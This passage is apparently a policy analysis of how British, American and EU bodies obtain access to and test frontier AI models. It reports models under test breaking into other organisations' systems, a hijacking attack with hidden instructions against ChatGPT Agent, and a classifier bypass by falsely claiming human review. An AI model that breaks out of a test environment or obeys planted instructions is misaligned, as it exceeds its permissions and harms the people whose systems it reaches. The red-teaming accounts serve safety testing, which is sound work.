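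A statute on model testing might not give the work to the centre. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would make pre-release reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency. The Commerce Department would write the regulations.

### Whether a statute protects an evaluation body

Transformer argues that a statute would protect the American centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The argument depends on the assumptions that a government can easily abolish or redirect a body without a statute, that a statute makes this difficult, and that a body whose existence and tasks are secure can do its job.

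A government can easily change a body that has no statute. The American centre received a new name and a new list of tasks in a single announcement. In October 2026 the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to presidential advisers, again without a vote in Congress. Even so, governments of different parties have kept these bodies, apparently because they found the work useful. Trump rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI but kept the testing centre that Biden's administration had founded. AISI continued after the British general election of 2024 brought a different party to power.

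A statute makes a body harder to abolish, because only the legislature can repeal it, but it protects the details of the mandate less well. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it became law, although the process took about eight months and needed the agreement of several institutions. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years. A fixed mandate is also a drawback in a field that changes this fast. Ministers turned the British taskforce into an institute within months, while a legislature might take years to add a new kind of risk to a statutory list. The American bill partly avoids this problem by letting the director define frontier systems and update the definition.

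Even if its existence and tasks are secure, a body needs money, staff and stable leadership to do its job. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, but Congress would still have to provide the money through separate spending laws. The AI Office has a strong statute but, by Christoph's account, far too few people for its duties. The June text requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director for the centre but sets no fixed term or limits on removal, so the White House could probably still dismiss a director within days, as it did in April 2026.

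It is even harder to secure officials' attention by law. The bill would guarantee the director a place in formal White House discussions of AI policy. According to Transformer, the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. A right to attend meetings would help in an orderly process, but it would not admit the director to private conversations or oblige anyone to listen.

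## Legal power to compel information from developers

Of the three evaluation bodies, only the EU's AI Office can legally require a developer to answer questions or open a model to testers. Some US authorities other than the testing centre can demand information from AI companies, but none specialises in testing models. The British government has promised a law on the most powerful models since 2024 but has not yet introduced one.

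The EU's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. During that year the AI Office could question developers but could not fine them for failing to answer. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that, in March 2026, an official of the office said some smaller companies had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information. The larger companies were reluctant to share even a summary of their training data, which the AI Act already required. According to the European Commission, companies whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

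### How a developer must report a powerful model

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

A developer normally learns that its model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations long before the model is finished. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and pass the threshold after 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the company has planned a three-month run, it knows on the first day that the model will qualify. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a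 notification as potentially due before training ends, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). As a result, the office may learn of a model months before the public does.

Officials may learn little, though, beyond the fact that a large model is coming. The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the condition, but this could be little more than an estimate of computing power, which would not show what the model can do.

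A company can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can add the model to the systemic-risk category. It must publish a list of the models in that category, while protecting trade secrets.

### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act already requires a company to keep, such as the technical description of a model and records of how the company assessed the model's risks. The Commission can also demand any additional information it needs to judge whether the company complies.

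Before formally requesting information, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company must then supply the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

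Officials can request information only to assess compliance, not just to learn about the industry. They would struggle to justify asking about a developer's plans for its next data centre, for example, even if the answer would be useful to an energy ministry. This limit is fairly loose for the most capable models, because their developers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and almost any evidence of a dangerous skill is relevant to whether they have done so.

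The Act also gives the Commission a second, somewhat wider route. It can demand information on behalf of a scientific panel of independent experts if the panel needs the information for its tasks and gives good reasons. Of the EU's powers, this is the closest to a right to request information because the government needs to understand something. The panel's tasks include advising the AI Office on systemic risks and evaluation methods. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

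### Compulsory evaluation

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model without the developer's consent. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test any general-purpose model if the developer's answers to its requests were insufficient to judge compliance. It can also test models with systemic risk to investigate EU-level risks, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, so it does not have to wait for an alert.

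The panel can send an alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. It must give its reasons and can rely on information it gathered on its own initiative. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex (2025), a site that reproduces EU legislation. The Commission can then use its powers to examine the matter but does not have to.

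Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface by which software sends questions to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. In July 2026 the Commission set out what this could involve in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Under the regulation, the office can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

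Other provisions deal with ways a developer could weaken a test while appearing to cooperate. The Commission can set minimum access speeds, because a developer could lower its model's score by slowing the testers' access. AISI found that models did better on its cyber tests when they could process more text, which slow access would limit. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging, the automatic recording of what users do, if this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. A company with the logs could see which questions the testers asked and perhaps train its next model to handle them.

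The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for private evaluation firms, since developers are often their customers. In an analysis of the AI Office published before the powers took effect, Christoph thought that very few independent evaluators were qualified to assess frontier models.

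Articles 91 and 92 give the office no right to search a developer's premises, so when it investigates a model, it depends on the company to produce the right documents and provide the right access. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which include products whose maker also built the underlying model.

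### The fine for refusing

A company that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or denies access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculated that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

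Article 101, in the version in force since July 2026, sets a single maximum fine for refusing information or access and for other breaches by providers of general-purpose models. Christoph wrote that refusals carry a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures may come from a different article, since Mondaq cites them as the maximum for providers of AI systems that mislead national authorities.

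If the maximum fine were 1% for refusing to answer and 3% for breaching the safety rules, a company hiding a serious breach might save money by refusing. Setting the same maximum for both reduces that incentive.

Imposing a fine would take time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that wanted to delay could probably keep testers from accessing a model for months, and might release a better one in the meantime.

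### The first requests

The AI Office used its power to request information almost as soon as it could. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may have come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology.

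On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Some were about safety and others about copyright. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright requests alone. In October, Virkkunen said the safety requests had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit the Commission's statement better than Mondaq's count does, because they add up to about 30.

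The safety requests covered model security, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. Of all the requests, these are the most likely to give officials information about frontier capabilities and risks.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training material and had not joined the office's informal talks. The office asked them for the summaries and an explanation of how they complied with copyright law. The answers may help authors find out whether a company used their work, but officials will probably learn much less from them about what the models can do.

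The Commission did not at first name the companies that had received its requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the Commission's spokesman said only that it was in close contact with both companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that both had received requests, as had Chinese companies.

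Mätzler notes that the office titled each document "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI products, a company may ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a false reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the company to answer, and Article 101 makes failure to comply a ground for a fine. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen also said that requests would "become mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A developer that ignored the letter because of its title would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

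None of the answers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office learned anything it did not already know from its informal talks. The office still prefers these talks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

Companies also have a reason to cooperate early. Many have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing that they comply with the Act. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns non-signatories, most prominently Meta, to expect more requests and more detailed questions. The threat of compulsion may therefore lead companies to share information even if the office never uses its powers, though outsiders cannot easily measure how much.

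### The missing British bill

No British law gives AISI the power to make developers hand over models or test results, or answer its questions. Before the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won, and in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for those companies but did not name a bill.

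In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within the next year. He wanted to make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, which would have strengthened AISI's position. The bill did not appear, and the Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had delayed it in favour of a more comprehensive one that would also deal with copyright.

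That bill has not appeared either. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it cannot make the government introduce a bill.

Even if ministers accepted the recommendation, AISI would not necessarily gain any powers. Parliament could give the new regulator the right to demand information and leave AISI in its ministry, dependent on developers' goodwill or on whatever the regulator chose to share. Kyle's narrower plan might have done more for AISI's knowledge of frontier models than a much larger bill would.

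Other British regulators can already demand documents from AI companies. The Information Commissioner can do so to enforce data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority can when it investigates a market. Neither could easily use these powers to ask whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

### American powers outside the testing centre

CAISI cannot compel developers to provide information either, although its parent, the Commerce Department, briefly could. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and give the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to gather information from industry for national defence.

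In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. Under the order, unlike most later proposals, the duty to report began with training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the model off the market. A future president could issue a similar order without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

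The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The agency could obtain internal records that no American tester has seen. But it usually investigates whether a company has deceived its customers, treated them unfairly or harmed competition, and these grounds are hard to apply to a secret model with no customers. It also has no general duty to share what it learns with CAISSI.

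Congress can demand information too. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). A company can decline to answer a senator's letter, but a committee subpoena is legally binding. The majority party controls the committees, so from January 2027 Democrats will largely decide whom to summon. Hearings can make facts public, but they usually follow an event that has already attracted attention.

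State laws in California, New York and Illinois now impose the most regular reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

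New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state laws make some disclosure mandatory, but the information goes to state officials. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government but is not required to.

### A model that nobody outside the company knows about

The hardest case for all these powers is a model that a company never releases. Suppose a developer in California trains a model far more capable than anything on sale, uses it only to speed up its own research, and tells nobody. A government would want to know about such a model more than almost any other.

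*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them, and sets out arguments on both sides. The argument for coverage draws on a passage in the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also tells providers to notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, well before any release.

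The argument against EU jurisdiction starts with the Act's scope. The clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The developer in the example has not placed this model on any market. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Commission's guidelines favour early notification, but they are not legally binding. The argument for EU jurisdiction would be stronger if engineers in the company's Paris office used the model every day than if all its users were in San Francisco.

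The AI Office may be able to get around this uncertainty. The developer probably sells other models in the EU, so the office can send it requests about its compliance with the Act. The office could routinely ask every large provider whether it has trained or is training any unreported model above the threshold. The developer would then have to admit the model's existence, lie and risk a fine, or refuse to answer on the ground that the Act does not cover the model. The office could learn a good deal from a refusal. It would need no prior suspicion to ask, so this precaution would take little effort.

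If the Commission does not routinely question developers, it would have to rely on others to alert it to possible violations. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) describes the confidential channels the Commission has opened for employees to report suspected violations. The scientific panel might also notice outside signs, such as large chip purchases with no new product to explain them, though the company might be using the chips to serve existing customers.

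In Britain, no one could legally compel a developer to disclose information about a model on the ground that it was dangerous. AISI could ask, and its regular contact with developers might help it suspect that information was missing, but the developer could stay silent without breaking any law on AI.

In the United States, California's law comes closest to covering the case because it applies to developers that have trained a frontier model, whether or not they release it. The company would have to give the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The state would have to rely on the company's honesty and the quality of its assessment, as it has no large team of testers to check either. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company that can afford to train such a model. The law also protects certain safety employees who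 warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

At the federal level, a congressional committee could subpoena the company, and the FTC could demand records if the matter fell within its inquiry. Both would need a reason to investigate. CAISI has the staff best able to understand the information but no power to demand it. Biden's executive order would have required the company to report the training run, but it has been revoked.

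A whistleblower might therefore be the only way for any of the three governments to find out. That is a weak basis for strategic awareness, because it depends on one person being willing to risk their career and knowing which office to contact.

### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

The main argument against compulsory powers is that they make companies more guarded. If an answer can lead to a fine, lawyers will write it. Engineers might otherwise tell a tester over the phone that a result worries them, but their employer will instruct them to say nothing. Some companies may avoid running a test if they would have to hand over the result. A formal request also has to specify the information it seeks, so a company can answer every question accurately without mentioning a strange behaviour that EU officials didn't think to ask about.

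The AI Office prefers informal talks, which suggests that its staff partly agree. The House bill on the American centre limits how governments may use what developers share, which reflects the same worry.

The argument for legal powers is that voluntary disclosure lasts only while it does the company little harm. A company will gladly share a result that makes its model look safe, and may share a mildly worrying one to keep a good relationship with the testers. It has the strongest reason to withhold results that could delay a profitable launch or lead to a lawsuit, so the missing information is likely to be the most important.

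The evidence is thin, and some of it supports both sides. Egan and colleagues describe a developer whose lawyers advised it against joint risk assessments with the US government. This shows that fear of legal consequences makes companies less open, as opponents of compulsion argue. But the system was voluntary, so the government had no way to get the results without the developer's cooperation. The larger companies' reluctance before August 2026 to share even summaries of their training data is better evidence for compulsion, because the law already required the summaries but there was not yet a penalty for withholding them.

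The power to compel information is also limited because a penalty deters a company only if it thinks it might be caught. A company with a turnover of €10 billion might face a fine of up to €300 million. If it sees a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most €30 million. If an honest answer would cost it €100 million by delaying a product, hiding the result pays financially unless the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. Reputational damage would change this calculation, but protected channels for employees and occasional direct tests probably encourage honesty more than a higher maximum fine would.

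Legal compulsion works best for facts that officials can name in advance, such as the amount of computing power, the existence of a model, the results of a specified test or the date of an incident. It works much less well for an engineer's hunch that a model is behaving oddly. To learn about hunches like that, testers need company staff who are willing to talk to them, and a government can demand documents while keeping those conversations going.

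## Access by agreement

The British and American testers can use unreleased models only because developers agree to give them access. Under a typical agreement, the developer lets the testers use a model before release and shares some internal information about it. The testers tell the developer what they find so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals discover them.

### The published terms

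The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Under the memoranda described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. In return, it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

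On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, assessments after release and other research. Experts from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, and concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. But the five companies did not include Meta.

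CAISI did not announce how long before a release it would receive a model, which models qualify, or what happens if a company withholds one. It described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in AI. Flexibility is useful when the tests keep changing, but a company can hardly break an agreement that specifies so little. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explanation, Transformer reported.

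AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together in May 2026, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Both provide for joint work to test the company's frontier models and assess their safeguards.

Google DeepMind's commitment to AISI is part of a wider deal with the British government. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published by AISI's parent ministry, DSIT, also gives British researchers priority access to the company's scientific AI tools. In the accompanying press release, DSIT (2025) described the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding. A company with several projects in a country has more to lose by falling out with the government, so a wide deal may make AISI's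 access more secure. It may also make ministers slower to complain if access gets worse, because complaining would put the other projects at risk.

### What developers hand over

Two companies published detailed accounts of what they gave the testers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased prototypes of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal rules on what counts as misuse. OpenAI also uses AI models to monitor conversations for danger. AISI could read these monitors' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, so it could see why a monitor had missed an attack. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts because it would have locked the testers out.

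Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both bodies. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the easiest version and then adapt it to each stronger defence. Testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, gave each message. The scores let them tell whether a failed attempt came close, while an outside attacker learns only whether a message got through.

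AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. With this help, testers can find weaknesses that ordinary criminals probably would not, so a long list of flaws doesn't show that a product is easy to misuse.

The companies also gave the testers staff time. AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to its results. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases.

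In exchange for access, a developer gets free work from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and foreign hackers that the developer could not legally learn on its own. It can also tell customers that a government has tested its product.

Much of this stays confidential. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan refused to give a running commentary, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By July he had told Parliament that AISI received recent core frontier models before release from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. His list did not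 include xAI or Meta.

### Forty evaluations and thirty models

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI has tested more than 30 models. CAISI counts evaluations rather than models and may have evaluated the same model several times, so these figures do not show that the American centre did more. CAISI's total can also include assessments of models after their release. AISI's figure also covers some released models, since its early work included an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models.

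Neither figure shows how long the testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled largely with an AI model, points out that even a published date would not settle this, because testers who receive a model seven days before launch may not spend seven days on it. They may also receive an early version that differs in important ways from the one released. A test of the model alone may reveal little about a product in which the model can browse the internet, run programs and use passwords.

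The counts also don't show how developers responded to the tests. A test adds one to the total whether the developer postponed a release because of it, fixed a few weaknesses, or filed the report and launched on schedule. In October 2024 AISI itself considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify that a system was safe, so an evaluation body can complete many tests without clearing any model for release.

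### Evidence that testing changed products

The best-documented American example is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in it. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take control of the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

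CAISI's early access to the product helped it understand the design, but it attacked the system after release. If the agreement had covered only the weeks before launch, the flaws might have stayed in a product that people were using.

AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how the company enforced its rules or to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI reports that by the end of the work, an attack that beat all the defences took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned the attacker. CEPA claims that the weaknesses AISI found would have let users develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5, but OpenAI makes neither claim.

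Government testers found that they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. They also devised a universal jailbreak, a method of evading the safeguards that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which like to appear responsible. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses their accounts, but NIST also benefits if the testing is seen as a success. The claim that testing led to fixes is still credible, because the details are specific and some are embarrassing. There is much weaker evidence that testing has ever stopped a release. All of these examples involve repairs to safeguards, which a company can usually make without giving up a launch.

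Companies have since given AISI more published credit than CAISI. Transformer observed in mid-2026 that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI has more than three times as many staff, which may explain much of the difference. But the ChatGPT Agent case shows that CAISI can find serious flaws, and a company could not publish what CAISI found in a classified test. The missing credits are therefore fair evidence that CAISI contributed less to these models' safeguards, but they reveal little about what it learned from the models.

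### Models that governments can test without asking

A government can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Its staff can download the weights and run the model on their own computers for as long as they like. The developer cannot watch the tests or switch off access. The testers can also retrain the model not to refuse requests, which shows what a criminal with the same weights could do.

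The American centre has used this freedom mainly on Chinese models, including those of DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek would have had little reason to volunteer for the September 2025 study in which CAISI reported that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Testers can also examine a closed model once it is on sale by using it as a customer would. In its April 2024 exercise, AISI found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards of publicly available models. This kind of testing is shallower, and a company that bans suspicious accounts may ban the testers' too.

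Independent testing of this sort starts too late, because by the time a government can download a dangerous model, so can everyone else. It also reveals nothing about the models that Chinese companies keep private. A government that tested only what it could get without consent would therefore know very little about upcoming models.

### The case for agreements, and September 2026

Agreements let governments start testing quickly. AISI had tested an unreleased frontier model by 2024, whereas until August 2026 the AI Office could not penalise a developer for refusing access. Agreements also make it easier for developers to be candid, since neither AISI nor CAISI can fine anyone for what it learns. They can also give evaluators very deep access.

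The drawback is that developers decide which models the testers see, and when. Some companies resisted from the beginning. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy separate demands in every jurisdiction and named the American institute as Meta's main government partner. His complaint was reasonable, since Meta might otherwise face dozens of similar tests, but it did not address the British government's need for information about Meta's models.

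AISI's position looked much stronger by spring 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview, and a minister told the House of Lords in June that it had seen both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not explained the decision, and British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

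Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted him but also gave the opposing view that Anthropic's refusal might have been a single decision, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether the company was still refusing.

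That launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it standing policy for every new frontier model.

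The administration dropped the request less than three weeks later, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is correct, AISI regained its access as it had lost it, through a decision in Washington over which Britain had no formal control.

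These events show a weakness in voluntary access that the usual argument about companies' incentives leaves out. A developer may be willing to cooperate with a foreign tester and still stop because its own government asks it to. AISI faces this problem with nearly every important model, while CAISI does not face it with American developers. A British law requiring access would only partly solve the problem, because a company might then have to choose between breaking that law and offending the US government.

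AISI also could not use its usual alternative of waiting for the launch and buying access, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The AI Office could in principle have demanded access to a model in the same position under Article 92. This would probably have been slow, but when a developer declines to give access, a slow legal power is more useful than an agreement.

### What three days would be worth

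Instead of refusing access outright, a developer that wants to look cooperative could offer AISI or CAISI three days with a model just before launch. Testers could still learn something useful in that time by running a prepared set of questions on many computers at once and comparing the scores with those of earlier models. They might also break the model's safeguards, since AISI needed about six hours to get hacking advice from an OpenAI chatbot in spring 2026.

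They would have much less chance of finding a subtle flaw. Suppose that a model has a serious weakness which takes testers ten days to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. If T is the average search time, the chance of finding the weakness within t days is

P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

With T = 10, testers have about a 26% chance of finding an existing weakness in three days and about an 86% chance in 20 days. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a clean result from a short test is weak evidence. If the testers initially thought there was a 50% chance of such a weakness, finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 43% after three days, but to about 12% after 20.

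The work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that deadlines pose another danger. Its testers first judged the two flaws harmless and changed their minds after further analysis. Close to a deadline, they might have reported their first conclusion. A deadline would also have left no time for the repeated rounds in which AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards and the company strengthened them.

A longer testing period burdens the developer, because its engineers must support the testers and it may have to delay a launch. The June 2026 executive order allows for government access of up to 30 days, but participation remains voluntary. The AI Office can set the conditions of a compulsory test, so a developer could not limit it to three days. But if the office needed months to begin, a minister might still find three days of testing before launch more useful than a month of testing afterwards.

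Short access to a model does the most harm when outsiders do not know that it was short. An evaluation body could reduce this harm by publishing, with each result, the number of days it had access, the version it tested and any material the developer refused to provide. Readers could then give less weight to a hurried test, and a company that offered three days would get less credit for it. Developers would have to accept a little less confidentiality, but they would not have to reveal anything about how the model works.

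### The AI Office's own test environments

The European Commission has begun to build secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to a September 2026 article by the German trade publication etailment, which relayed a report by the technology news site Heise. The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but declined to discuss details, including which versions of the models it might test.

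After that summer's break-ins by models under test, a public tester would need to be sure that no model could escape from its secure environment. It would also need to keep intruders out, because holding a copy of a frontier model's weights would make it an attractive target for spies.

Evaluating a model requires the developer's cooperation, even though the AI Office has legal powers. If the office wants to run the model on its own machines, the developer has to supply the weights, the software that runs them and advice on the right hardware. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the two have to set up a fast and confidential connection. A company could obey an order to do either and still make the work slow and frustrating. The office therefore needs some of the goodwill that AISI relies on, although its ability to fine companies gives it a stronger bargaining position.

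### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded within it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

An evaluator embedded in a company for months could observe much that government testers never see, including unfinished models and models that the company uses only for its own research. They would also have time to notice strange results and ask the company's engineers about them. If the companies give them that freedom, embedded evaluators could fill the largest gap in what AISI and CAISI know.

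An embedded evaluator's findings will help a government only if the evaluator is allowed to share them with it. A private organisation that reports to the company's board may make the company safer without informing ministers. An embedded evaluator is also unlikely to have the classified information that some weapons assessments require.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes giving federally funded research centres a role in the classified assessments that the June order created. These centres do not depend on developers for money, so they have no stake in the result. Her proposal concerns a different programme, but the same reasoning applies to embedded evaluators, who have a reason to soften bad news if the developer pays them and can replace them.

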